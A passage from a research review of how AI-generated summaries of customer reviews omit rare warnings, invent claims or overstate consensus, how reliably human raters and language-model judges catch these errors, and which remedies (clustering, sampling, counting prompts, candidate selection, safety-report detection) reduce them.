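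No short summary could include everything, so a reverse check also needs a way to identify the omissions that matter. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested a simple fact-by-fact method without one on notes of medical consultations. The method extracted about 62 facts from each consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover all of them. It flagged 98.7% of the notes that had no real omission, because doctors don't write down everything a patient mentions.

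The individual checks were more useful than that result implies. With a threshold on the overall score, the same method flagged 20.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 10.0% of complete notes. The best of eight designs it was compared with flagged 8.3%, with 6.5% false alarms. The best method in the study caught a little over a third, so most omissions went unnoticed. Omissions might be harder to catch in summaries of reviews, since hundreds of people may contribute facts and no professional standard defines a complete summary.

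*OmitEHR* (2026), also about medical records, assesses importance separately from coverage. It estimates the probability that a clinician would include each sentence of the record in a summary, keeps the most probable ones, and reports any that are missing from the actual summary. A hospital can adjust how many sentences it keeps, either to catch more omissions or to give staff less to review.

A review site could copy this design, but not its way of learning what is important. *OmitEHR* learns this from clinicians' summaries, but human-written summaries of reviews often leave out complaints that only one reviewer made. A review site would instead need examples that people had rated for seriousness.

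All these methods search the summary's text for the missing opinion. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) instead changes a fact in the source and measures how much the change lowers the probability a language model assigns to the existing summary. If changing "I got food poisoning" to "I enjoyed the dinner" makes almost no difference, the summary probably omits the illness. The method distinguished omitted facts from included ones with four open models, although the results also depended on how the source worded the fact.

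When several reviews repeat an opinion, this method could wrongly treat it as omitted from the summary. If seven guests praise the clean rooms, changing one of their reviews leaves six that still support the summary's praise. A warning from a single guest doesn't have this problem, so the method may suit rare warnings better than popular opinions, though someone would still have to choose which facts to test.

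## How reliable are human and language-model judges of these errors?

Researchers usually ask people, and increasingly language models, to judge which opinions a summary should contain and whether a missing one matters. They also test automatic checks against people's ratings, so mistakes in the ratings can make a check look better or worse than it is.

### What human raters can notice

A rater can confirm that "The rooms were clean" has support by finding one review that says so. But to check whether the summary left out a warning, the rater has to read every review and remember what was in it. A typical hotel in SPACE has a hundred reviews totaling about 16,000 words, which take more than an hour to read. Bhaskar and colleagues doubt that even a dedicated evaluator could sift through a very large set of reviews.

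The three of them rated summaries for 50 combinations of a hotel and an aspect, and for 50 Amazon products and Yelp businesses. They measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where P is the observed rate of agreement and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

| Quality rated | Hotels | Products and businesses |
|---|---|---|
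| Support in the reviews (their "factuality") | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Choice of the most widely held views (their "faithfulness") | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Showing which of two opposing views is more popular | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.64 | 0.15 |

Kappa can be low even when raters nearly always agree. Suppose two raters each give full marks to 95% of the summaries. They would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so if they actually agree 93% of the time, kappa is only 0.26. This probably explains the kappa of 0.15 for relevance, because the product summaries averaged at least 4.90 out of 5 on it. The hotel summaries ranged from 2.30 to 4.60, which gave the raters clearer differences to agree on.

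It doesn't explain the drop in agreement on support, since the hotel scores were closer to the maximum than the product scores. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some qualities were harder to define for products because there was no set aspect. That explanation makes sense for choosing the most important views, but less so for deciding whether a review supports a claim. GPT-3.5's product summaries scored lower for support, so the raters may have seen more borderline claims.

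High averages can also hide serious errors. An average of 2.85 out of 3 for support could mean that about one summary in seven had a small fault, or that one in thirteen got the lowest possible score. Agreement among raters doesn't show that they were right, either. All three raters could overlook the same report of food poisoning, or notice it and still give the summary full marks for choosing the most widely held views.

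Siledar and colleagues had three master's students rate product summaries, then discuss any ratings that differed by two or more points until the ratings were at most one point apart. Agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (also 1 for perfect agreement), rose from 0.50 before discussion to 0.80 after. The discussions may have corrected oversights, but the 0.80 doesn't show how well three people would agree independently.

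### Crowdworkers and hotel highlights

Schmidtová and colleagues show that human checking can be very unreliable. They recruited 124 crowdworkers to check their second set of hotel highlights and mark any words that contradicted the hotel's description, were absent from it or were misleading in context. The workers found no error in 58% of the 496 highlights. They marked misleading content in 19%, information absent from the description in 20% and contradictions in 7%.

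Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, despite a bonus for doing so. When experts at the company examined 60 of the marked passages, 32 contained no error. Of the rest, 13 were unlikely to draw complaints, 13 might draw them, and two were serious enough to risk a compensation claim or damage to the company's reputation. The true share of faulty highlights is therefore probably well below 42%.

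The false alarms were more common with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers marked a detail as an error when they couldn't find it quickly, although the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search. Checking against a hundred reviews would make this problem worse, and a search for "clean" would miss "spotless". The highlights were based on guest reviews as well as descriptions, so a detail missing from the description could still have come from a guest.

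### How a language-model judge works

A language-model judge receives the reviews, the summary and a rubric, which is a set of written instructions for marking. It returns scores, a list of errors or both. Aghaebe and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a detailed rubric for summaries of film reviews, with three steps:

1. List eight to twenty distinct opinions from the reviews. For each, note the aspect, whether the opinion is positive or negative, how strong it is, and whether it belongs to a majority, a minority or one side of an even split.
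2. Mark each opinion as covered accurately, covered but distorted, or missing. A wrong impression of how common it is counts as a distortion. Then list any opinions in the summary that the reviews don't support.
3. Give whole-number scores for coverage, sentiment, contrast, prevalence and support.

In principle, this would catch all three faulty summaries of the ten hotel reviews. It would flag the heated pool as unsupported, "All guests found the rooms clean" as distorted, and the food poisoning as missing.

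The weak point is the first step, in which the judge reduces a film's reviews, 94 on average, to no more than twenty opinions. If it drops a rare warning here, it can't mark that warning as missing from the summary. The rubric also records how strongly a reviewer felt rather than how dangerous the problem was, so an angry complaint about curtains could rank above a calm report of food poisoning.

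The researchers read summaries for 50 films themselves, and their assessments mostly matched the judge's scores. But they chose films for which the judge had given clearly different scores, and one of the methods they compared was their own. Their assessments support the judge's scores where the differences are large, such as between GPT-5 and the failing Llama models, but not where they are small, such as 6.66 against 6.36 for contrast.

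### How well judges agree with people

Several benchmarks compare language-model judges with human raters more systematically. For *OpinSummEval*, Shen and Wan (2023) had two people rate the output of 14 systems on 100 sets of Yelp reviews. Siledar and colleagues used 13 summaries for each of 32 Amazon products, and *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* used 14 for each of 50 products. The summaries in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* cover public opinions rather than reviews.

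| Benchmark | Summaries | Qualities rated | Correlation between judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Wan | 1,400 | 4 | 0.25 to 0.42 (Kendall) |
| Siledar and colleagues | 416 | 7 | 0.60 to 0.80, average 0.70 (Spearman) |
| *LLMs as Architects and Critics* | 700 | 7 | Average 0.74 (Spearman) |
| *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* | 750 | 4 | Never above 0.40 |

The first two rows are for judges based on GPT-3.5. Kendall correlations are usually lower than Spearman correlations for the same data, but that explains only part of the gap. Both studies used GPT-3.5 with G-Eval, a common method for prompting judges, to assess whether summaries conveyed the reviewers' sentiment. Shen and Wan found a Kendall correlation of 0.34, while Siledar and colleagues found 0.61, probably in part because they averaged about 100 answers for each score.

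The choice of systems may have helped more. Three of the 13 summaries for each product came from older systems, which averaged 1.38 to 2.74 out of 5 for support, while the nine large language models averaged 4.35 to 4.96. A judge that gave the older systems one score and everything else a higher one would have a Spearman correlation of about 0.73 with people's rankings if people ranked the older systems last for every product and ranked the other ten summaries without ties. The GPT-3.5 judge's correlation for support was 0.71, which alone can't show whether it did more than separate old systems from new ones.

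The 0.74 is more impressive, because all 14 systems were language models and their average support scores ranged only from 3.86 to 4.15. But each product had only about ten reviews of 18 words each, plus a description and specifications. Checking a weight or a grip size against a specification is much easier than finding one complaint in 16,000 words of hotel reviews.

A benchmark can also reward the wrong behaviour. None of Shen and Wan's four qualities directly covers invented claims. One of them, "self-coherence", favours summaries without conflicting opinions, so a summary that accurately reports that guests disagreed about the rooms could score lower. A judge that matched these ratings perfectly might still be poor at detecting hallucination or overstated consensus.

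The public-opinion benchmark largely avoids the memory problem. Each of its 4,500 raters wrote down their own opinion, then rated how well a summary represented it, so they had only one opinion to check for. Larger language models' ratings of representativeness correlated with the raters' at about 0.30 to 0.35. Each item had only one human rating, and such ratings are noisy, which limits how high any correlation could go. But noise can't fully explain the models' low correlations, because the judge model trained on these ratings reached about 0.48 overall, while the best general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached about 0.20.

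Agreement also depends on whose ratings the judge is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one language-model judge with two panels of people who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. Both product benchmarks used raters who worked or studied in opinion summarisation, so the high correlations they reported may not hold for ordinary shoppers.

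A judge's accuracy also depends on the source text. *Rating Roulette* (2025) tested three language-model judges on sets of summaries that people had labelled as consistent or inconsistent with their sources. Even after a majority vote over three runs, accuracy varied greatly between datasets. Newer and larger models generally did better, but Qwen 3, the best judge overall, did not lead on every dataset.

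### Judges of the hotel highlights

Schmidtová and colleagues gave three language models the same task as the crowdworkers. The two groups of workers each marked a little under 320 passages on average. GPT-4o marked 556, often for nonsensical reasons, while Gemma 3 marked 178. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but accurately. The models marked more errors when they were told to be more lenient and shown an example of a correct highlight.

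The researchers conclude that no model agreed with people as well as the two groups of people agreed with each other. Their figures support this for longer descriptions, where the groups' marks overlapped with an F1 score of 0.34 and GPT-4o scored at most 0.26 against either group. But for shorter descriptions, GPT-4o scored 0.27 and 0.29, about the same as the 0.28 between the groups. This similarity reflects the weak human baseline more than GPT-4o's ability, since over half the sampled human marks were wrong. Gemma 3 and o3-mini both passed an attention check that most workers failed, so they could at least detect an obvious invention.

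### Shared blind spots, fluency and length

A model that judges its own summary may overlook the same review it missed when writing. Siledar and colleagues warn that judges could favour text written by language models, but they didn't test for this. GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B each served as both summariser and judge, so the researchers could have compared each judge's scores for its own summaries with the human ratings to see whether it scored them too high. No such experiment on review summaries seems to exist.

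A judge from a different company than the summariser may still miss omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the study of medical notes, tested judges from the GPT and Gemini families, and both were much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content. Both families share this weakness, but because the researchers planted the errors, the study doesn't show that a judge misses the same details that a summariser from its own family leaves out.

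In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), people rated summaries by humans and language models on several qualities, using a five-point scale. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and support, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than those of GPT and Claude for coherence. A single overall rating could therefore favour a smoother summary over a more accurate one, which is a good reason to rate the qualities separately.

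It's less clear whether fluency misleads language-model judges of review summaries. In Shen and Wan's study, ChatGPT's scores agreed most closely with people's on readability, but that doesn't show that readability raised its other scores. Aghaebe and colleagues told their judge to assume that every summary was fluent and to ignore style, but they didn't test whether it ignored style. Researchers could test this directly by rewriting a summary in clumsier prose, keeping its claims the same, and checking whether its support score fell.

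No one seems to have run such a test of length on review summaries either. Longer summaries often cover more opinions, so scoring them higher isn't necessarily a bias. Siledar and colleagues' human raters gave GPT-4 the highest coverage score of any system but the lowest relevance score of any large language model, because it included as many details as it could. Padding a summary with repetition would show whether a judge rewards length itself.

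### Missing what is absent

The evidence on omissions is much stronger, though it comes mainly from other kinds of text. In the medical study, researchers edited consultation notes by removing, adding or altering a fact. They tested whether eight versions of a GPT-family judge scored the faulty note below the original. The judges scored it lower for 79% to 94% of the notes with added or altered content, but for only 50% to 63% of those with omissions, where guessing would give 50%.

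Telling the judge to look for missing information didn't solve the problem. Judges that gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a note was accurate and complete flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of those without. The instruction mostly made them more likely to flag any note. Even the best judge did worse when a fragment of the missing fact remained in the note. In a review summary, a phrase such as "some issues with the food" might similarly lead a judge to treat a report of food poisoning as covered.

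These judges had to answer without extended reasoning, so the figures may understate what current models can do. A version of the Gemini-family judge that used reasoning did better, but it still found only about 20% of the omissions, with false alarms below 4%. Physicians may not find omissions especially hard to catch. In an earlier experiment cited in the study, they caught omissions in AI-drafted patient messages about as often as factual errors, finding a quarter to a third of each.

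Other studies have similar findings. *COVERAGE-TRACE* asked Qwen2.5-14B eight times whether a meeting summary had an omission, and used the share of "yes" answers as a score. The score was higher for a summary with an omission than for a complete one only 55% of the time. *AbsenceBench* (2025), which tests whether models can identify deleted text, found that the task was harder when there were fewer deletions. This suggests that models may struggle to detect omissions in review summaries, where the most important omission may be a single warning.

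The fact-by-fact method described earlier did better on the medical notes, though it still missed most omissions. The rubric for film reviews also lists the opinions before checking them, so it should work better than asking whether anything is missing. Researchers could measure how much better by removing known warnings from otherwise good summaries and counting how many the judge reports as missing.

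The judge would also need clear rules about which omissions are serious. Two language models grading the importance of medical details without written rules had a kappa of only 0.18. Another pair reached 0.66 with a rubric, although they graded a different set of details, so the rubric may not account for all of the improvement. Clinicians who applied the rubric matched the existing grades exactly in 25 of 32 cases and differed by one grade in the other seven. A travel site would need to write its own rubric.

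## What reduces the errors, and at what cost?

Developers can change a language model's input, its instructions, or what happens to its output. Changing the input can add a warning from a review that the model would not otherwise have received, while changes made after the summary is written can only select from, correct or withhold the model's text.

| Remedy | Error it mainly targets | Main cost |
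|---|---|---|
| Group opinions before writing | Hallucination, skipped aspects | Processing every review; rare opinions may drop out |
| Select a sample that matches the full set | Omission of common topics | Rare topics may get no place |
| Tell the model to count or to be fair | Overstated consensus | Little money, but the gains are small and uneven |
| Write several summaries and keep one | Wrong overall verdict | Several times the writing cost |
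| Publish nothing if no summary passes | Any error the check can detect | Some products have no summary |
| Link claims to reviews | Hallucination | Less fluent text, and readers have to click |
| Detect safety reports separately | Omission of warnings | People have to check the matches |

### Grouping by meaning

HIRO, the system from Hosking and colleagues, assigns every review sentence a path through a tree with twelve levels. Hosking and colleagues designed the upper levels to separate topics and the lowest to group sentences with the same meaning. HIRO then scores each branch q for hotel e:

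score(q, e) = tp(q, e) × ibp(q)

Here tp is the share of the hotel's reviews with a sentence on that branch. The other factor, ibp, is larger for opinions that are rare across the whole set of hotels, E:

ibp(q) = (α + |E|) / (α + Σ tp(q, e′)), summed over all hotels e′ in E

The constant α, which Hosking and colleagues set to 6, stops very rare opinions from getting enormous scores. HIRO passes the sentences from the eight highest-scoring branches to a language model, which writes the summary.

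Suppose there are 50 hotels, and only one has any reports of food poisoning.

| Opinion | Share of this hotel's reviews | Average share across 50 hotels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise at night | 20% | 5% | 1.32 |
| Clean rooms | 70% | 70% | 0.96 |
| Food poisoning, 1 review in 10 | 10% | 0.2% | 0.92 |
| Food poisoning, 1 review in 100 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.09 |

Comparing hotels makes the food poisoning warning more likely to appear in the summary, because an unusual complaint counts for about nine times its share. In a set of ten reviews, one report of food poisoning scores almost as high as the comments about clean rooms. But the score still falls as the number of reviews grows, and in a set of a hundred the same report would probably fall outside the top eight. The designers intended this, and they criticise a competing summary for mentioning a single guest's opinion.

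In a test with 900 pairwise ratings, people preferred HIRO's summaries to those of every other system tested, including the language model HIRO uses, prompted directly. That model had received only eight reviews, while the judges saw 50, so the comparison favoured HIRO. In a fairer test with the same language model, k-means, a standard clustering method, formed the groups instead. HIRO's summaries were much less generic than the k-means ones, and their claims were about as common in the reviews. One judge noted that only HIRO had mentioned a product's high failure rate, so grouping can bring out a serious defect if enough buyers report it.

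### Grouping by aspect

*Decomposed Opinion Summarization with Verified Aspect-Aware Modules* uses three prompts. In the first, a language model reads each review along with written definitions of the aspects and marks the passages about each aspect. A passage can span several sentences and belong to more than one aspect. The model then condenses the passages on each aspect into a short summary and combines these summaries into one text.

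MOSAIC, from Singh and Choudhari, adds more steps:

1. A model lists the themes in the reviews, and the system drops rare themes and merges near-duplicates. People can correct the list.
2. The model extracts opinions on the remaining themes three times, with the themes in a different order each time, so that one it misses in one run may turn up in another.
3. The model checks each extracted opinion against the original review and discards false matches.
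4. The system clusters similar opinions and keeps three examples from each cluster.
5. The model summarises each theme and then combines the theme summaries.

The third step directly guards against hallucination, because it can remove an invented opinion before the model starts writing. It also requires many prompts. If each prompt covers one review, a tour with 400 reviews needs 1,200 prompts for extraction alone, plus a check for every opinion extracted.

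Singh and Choudhari compare the methods on SPACE hotel reviews. They took the scores for every system but their own from the aspect-module paper. AlignScore and G-Eval both measure how well the reviews support a summary, and all scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Aspect coverage | AlignScore | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Repeated summaries of chunks, Llama 70B | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
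| Aspect modules, Llama 70B | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| MOSAIC, Llama 70B | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Aspect modules, GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| MOSAIC, GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.90 |

The three Llama rows are the most useful because they all use the same language model. Grouping by aspect scored higher than repeated summarising on both support measures, though by only 0.04 on G-Eval. MOSAIC's extra steps raised AlignScore further with Llama but not with GPT-4o. HIRO ranks second on one measure and last on the other, so it would be unwise to choose a system on either score alone.

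On reviews of sports shoes, the aspect modules improved coverage much more clearly than support. With the small Llama 8B model, coverage rose from 0.58 with repeated summarising to 0.77 with the modules. AlignScore rose only from 0.66 to 0.69, and G-Eval fell from 0.80 to 0.78. The coverage scores given earlier, 0.54 for HIRO and 0.86 for the aspect modules with GPT-4o, are also for shoes, where the gap was much wider than on hotels. The modules' lead in coverage may come partly from the measure, which uses the method's own aspect-marking prompt to determine what a summary covers.

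### Merging opinions outside the language model

Aghaebe and colleagues take the weighing of opinions away from the language model. For each film review, a model extracts verdicts on up to seven fixed aspects, such as (plot, positive). An algorithm then considers every possible set of overall verdicts, ω, and measures how far each one is from the verdicts of each critic, K₁ to Kₙ. It chooses the ω that minimises

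D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

and averages the verdicts if several sets tie. A language model turns each merged verdict into a sentence, then combines the sentences into a summary.

Aghaebe and colleagues present this as an alternative to majority voting, but whether it differs from voting depends on f. Suppose seven guests call the rooms clean and one calls them dirty. The verdict "clean" contradicts one guest, and "dirty" contradicts seven. If f adds up the disagreements, "clean" wins, as in a vote, and the summary omits the complaint. If f takes the largest single disagreement, the two verdicts tie, and the summary would call the cleanliness mixed, as if guests were evenly split. In both cases, the reader doesn't learn that the split was seven to one.

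The table compares the direct method, in which the language model combines the reviews itself, with merging. The scores are GPT-4.1's ratings from 1 to 10, with the direct method's score first.

| Model | Stating disagreements | Conveying prevalence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 1.18 → 6.42 | 1.31 → 6.62 | 2.16 → 7.94 |
| Llama 8B | 3.25 → 6.79 | 3.52 → 6.96 | 4.96 → 8.31 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 → 6.71 | 6.67 → 6.93 | 8.73 → 8.20 |
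| GPT-5 | 6.66 → 5.13 | 6.83 → 6.23 | 8.11 → 8.52 |

Merging greatly improved the small Llama models' results, although some of the gain came simply from producing complete text. It made GPT-5 worse at reporting disagreement. Merging would probably do more harm than good on a site that uses a strong recent model, but it might be worthwhile on one that needs a small, cheap model.

### Does grouping drop rare opinions?

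All four methods can lose the food poisoning report, but at different points. HIRO may rank it too low. MOSAIC may drop it with the rare themes, or later during clustering, which leaves out points with too few close neighbours. If the system passes on only clustered opinions, a lone report would not reach the summary.

Belief merging keeps the sentiment of each opinion but loses the details. "The buffet gave me food poisoning" becomes (food, negative), the same as a complaint about cold toast. This may also inflate the method's support scores, since a vague statement that opinions on the food were mixed is easy to support.

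The aspect modules seem the safest of the four for rare warnings because they have no minimum frequency, but they depend on the list of aspects. The hotel list has only SPACE's six aspects, without the miscellaneous category included for shoes, so a theft from the car park has no obvious place. Food poisoning fits under food, but the model may reduce it to "some problems with the food" when it condenses the passages. The paper criticises HIRO's reliance on majority opinion for fields such as scientific peer review, where one well-argued objection can matter more than several compliments.

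Singh and Choudhari make a reasonable case that clustering can help preserve minority opinions. Seventy near-identical remarks about a friendly guide may crowd out a complaint about the pickup, and keeping only three of them leaves more room for it. But three examples from a cluster of seventy look the same as three from a cluster of five. Unless the prompt also gives the size of each cluster, the model has no basis for choosing between "most" and "a few", so clustering could reduce omissions but make wrong quantifiers more common.

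Clustering also had little benefit for support in their own test on tours. With GPT-4o, it raised AlignScore from 0.904 to 0.909 and left G-Eval almost unchanged. With Llama, G-Eval rose from 0.631 to 0.684, but AlignScore fell from 0.935 to 0.933.

### Selecting a matching sample

A cheaper approach is to give the summarizing model fewer reviews. Marozzo and Iannicelli choose about 20 whose mix of sentiments, topics and emotions matches the full set, which reduces the input by about 97%. Smaller classifiers still have to label every review first, so the total saving is less than 97%.

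Their fastest method fills quotas. A slower one picks reviews one at a time from those the quotas still allow, each time choosing the review x with the lowest score:

score(x, i) = α(i) · D(x) + (1 − α(i)) · (1 − relevance(x))

D(x) measures how far the sample's mix would differ from the full set's if x joined it, and relevance(x) reflects how many common topic words x contains. The weight α(i) falls from near 1 to 0 as the sample fills up. Marozzo and Iannicelli describe this as favouring relevance early and a matching mix later, but the formula does the reverse. The last places therefore go to reviews full of common topic words, which makes unusual complaints less likely to be included.

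The slowest method, KDE, has no quotas and considers every remaining review at each step. Its samples of 20 scored best across the hotel, product and election datasets.

| Selection method | Topic overlap with full set | Similarity to full-set summary | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 0.68 | 0.87 | 1,526 |
| Quotas | 0.67 | 0.85 | 1,479 |
| Random | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1,120 |

The quota method achieves nearly the same result with much less computation, so KDE seems hard to justify for most sites. KDE also wouldn't reliably keep a rare warning in the sample, because it penalises differences between the sample and the full set. One food poisoning report in 500 reviews is 0.2% of the full set but would be 5% of a sample of 20. A site could keep such warnings by choosing the sample as usual and then adding every safety report to it.

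### Asking for fairness, or for a count

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Zhang and colleagues added their definition of fairness to the instructions for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the share of summaries that were unfair by their measures fell from 51.11% to 47.48%, which is still nearly half. The analysis used the Claritin tweets, so the gain on hotel reviews could be different.

A vaguer instruction has even less effect. *REFER* (Huang, Fayek and Zhang, 2025) tested the instruction "be fair with your output" on sets of eight Amazon reviews. The unfair rate fell by about one point for GPT-3.5 Turbo, didn't change for GPT-4o mini and rose by about two points for Llama 3 8B.

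REFER asks the model to count the positive and negative reviews, rather than appealing to fairness, and then to write a balanced summary that reflects those numbers. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people often reason better about "8 out of 100" than about a probability. Huang and colleagues tested it with five models on 900 sets of reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest leaned three to one in one direction or the other.

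The most informative measure of REFER's effect is the gap between the mix of opinions in the summary and the mix in the source, where lower is better. In the main results for reviews, basic REFER reduced the gap by 3.50 points for GPT-4o mini but increased it by 5.90 for Llama 3 8B. Adding REFER to a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap by 4.30 points for GPT-4o mini and 4.07 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but increased it by 1.00 for Llama 3 70B and 4.44 for Llama 3 8B.

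The 3.50-point improvement reported for GPT-4o mini may belong to GPT-4o. In a breakdown by type of review set, GPT-4o mini's gap averages about 0.29 both with and without basic REFER, while GPT-4o's falls from about 0.31 to 0.29. The main results, however, show GPT-4o getting slightly worse. The two sets of figures would mostly agree if the two models were swapped in the main results. Either way, one model improved by a few points and the other improved little or not at all.

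Llama 3 8B's poor results are easier to explain. In one example about a water filter, it did not count the reviews as requested and opened with "mixed reviews". Llama 3 70B began by stating that four of the eight reviews were positive and four negative, which is more useful to a reader.

The unfair rate, by contrast, is almost uninformative for the tweets. It was 66.67% for most combinations of model and prompt, as expected if the measure attributes about half of every summary to each side. All the evenly split sets would then pass and all the lopsided ones would fail, whatever the summary contains.

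REFER also barely reduced the gap where it was largest. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o mini's gap was 0.13 when most reviews were positive and 0.45 when most were negative. This suggests that the summaries leaned towards praise, although the classifier that labelled their sentences could lean the same way. When most reviews were negative, the gap was 0.46 with basic REFER and 0.44 with the step-by-step version.

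The fairest summaries came from a prompt that supplied the true counts. Huang and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because accurate counts are often unavailable. But most review sites collect star ratings, which would give a good approximation with almost no extra work. It seems better to state the numbers in the prompt than to ask a language model to work them out.

Overall counts don't show how many people hold each opinion. "Seven positive, three negative" doesn't show whether the three complaints were about noise or food poisoning. For that, the prompt would need a count for each group of opinions, such as "cleanliness: seven praise, one complaint". A grouping system can supply those counts if it keeps them.

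### Choosing among several summaries

DeYoung and colleagues leave the writer as it is and select from its output. For each film, the model writes five different summaries. A classifier labels each critic's review as positive or negative, and the share of positive reviews becomes the target, z. A second model, g, scores the sentiment of each candidate summary y, and the system keeps the one with the smallest

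|g(y) − z|

The table shows how closely the sentiment of the chosen summaries followed the Tomatometer, again measured by R². In the last column, the system used the Tomatometer score itself as the target.

| Model | One summary | Best of five, estimated target | Best of five, true target |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.566 | 0.723 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.749 | 0.890 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.769 | 0.900 |
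| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.814 | 0.914 |

The weaker systems improved greatly, but GPT-4 hardly improved at all. Choosing among GPT-4's five summaries with the true target raised its score to 0.914, so it often seems to have written one that fit better. The estimated target was apparently not accurate enough to find it. Star ratings might work better than a classifier here too.

These gains are probably overstated, because the same sentiment model chose the summaries and then graded them. Two of the researchers therefore compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries without knowing which method had produced each one, and they significantly preferred the sentiment of the selected summaries. But DeYoung and colleagues drew those pairs from the 20% of cases where the two summaries differed most in sentiment, so the test doesn't show how often an ordinary reader would notice an improvement.

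Selecting summaries for a single quality can make them worse in other ways. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the target score was 0.37, and the closest of the five candidate summaries scored 0.406. That summary ends with the unfinished sentence "The script". A nearly identical candidate without the fragment scored 0.434, so the method would have chosen the unfinished summary.

This method requires generating five candidate summaries instead of one, then scoring them. The candidates also have to differ from one another. PRIMERA reached 0.749 when the researchers penalised similar candidates, but only 0.685 when they took the top five from its normal search.

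A sentiment target corrects a summary's overall verdict but not its individual claims. A summary can have the right tone even if it mentions a pool that doesn't exist or omits reports of food poisoning. A developer could instead generate several candidate summaries and keep the one with the fewest unsupported claims, or the one that covers a list of required warnings. Neither rule would help if every candidate had the same fault.

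### Publishing nothing

If no candidate is good enough, the system can withhold the summary. DeYoung and colleagues tried this only on their medical reviews, where the system withheld the summary unless a candidate agreed with most of the trials about whether a treatment had a significant effect.

Withholding summaries that failed the check removed 45% of GPT-4's summaries, and the accuracy of the rest was 64%, the same as before. It removed 28% of PRIMERA's and raised accuracy by about two percentage points. Withholding depends on an accurate check, and this one used a classifier that was often wrong, even about human-written summaries.

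A missing summary does less harm on a hotel page because people can still read the reviews. Tripadvisor's rule of removing summaries from listings with serious safety reports relies on this, but readers then have to find the warning themselves.

### Linking claims to reviews

Links to the source reviews let readers check a claim. They are easiest to provide when the system writes each sentence from a single group of reviews, as one version of HIRO does. Another version writes the whole summary at once from all the groups, so it is unclear which group a sentence came from. People preferred the text written all at once, although the sentence-by-sentence version was more detailed and easier to trace. A site therefore has to choose between smoother prose and more precise links.

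A link can also point to weak evidence. One HIRO summary described rooms as small, loud and in need of renovation, but its linked evidence included the remark "Only one mirror in the room", which doesn't support any of those claims. An entailment model could test each claim against its linked reviews before publication. This would take far fewer comparisons than testing each claim against every review, though it might reject a true claim if the supporting reviews weren't linked.

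Singh and Choudhari tested a related feature on live travel pages. Visitors could click on a theme, such as "Amazing Sights", to see the matching reviews. Revenue per visitor rose by 1.5%, which was significant at p < 0.1, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05. Links to reviews therefore needn't hurt sales. The test didn't measure whether visitors noticed more errors or warnings.

Links do little to reduce omissions, because a warning missing from the summary has no link to click. A list of themes could help if it included "Illness reports", but MOSAIC's frequency filter would tend to remove such a theme.

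### Finding safety reports separately

Summaries need to include rare dangers even when few reviews mention them. A site could run a detector for them on every review before any sampling or grouping, have a person check the matches, and add the confirmed reports to the summary.

Suppose five of a hotel's 2,000 reviews report food poisoning, and the detector finds 90% of such reports but also flags 1% of the other reviews. It would produce about 24 matches, of which four or five would be real. One person could read those in a few minutes, unlike the 400 or so matches from the entailment search described earlier. But a hotel with no cases would still have about 20 false matches, so a site with many thousands of hotels would have a lot to read. These error rates are illustrative, and a site would have to measure its own.

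A template could supply the wording of a warning, such as "Five of 2,000 reviews in the past year report food poisoning", with a link to the five reviews. A language model then could not soften the warning or change the number. The count would also show readers how common the reports are.

As with the entailment search, the site would have to decide in advance which dangers to look for, and a broader detector would send more harmless complaints to the people checking.
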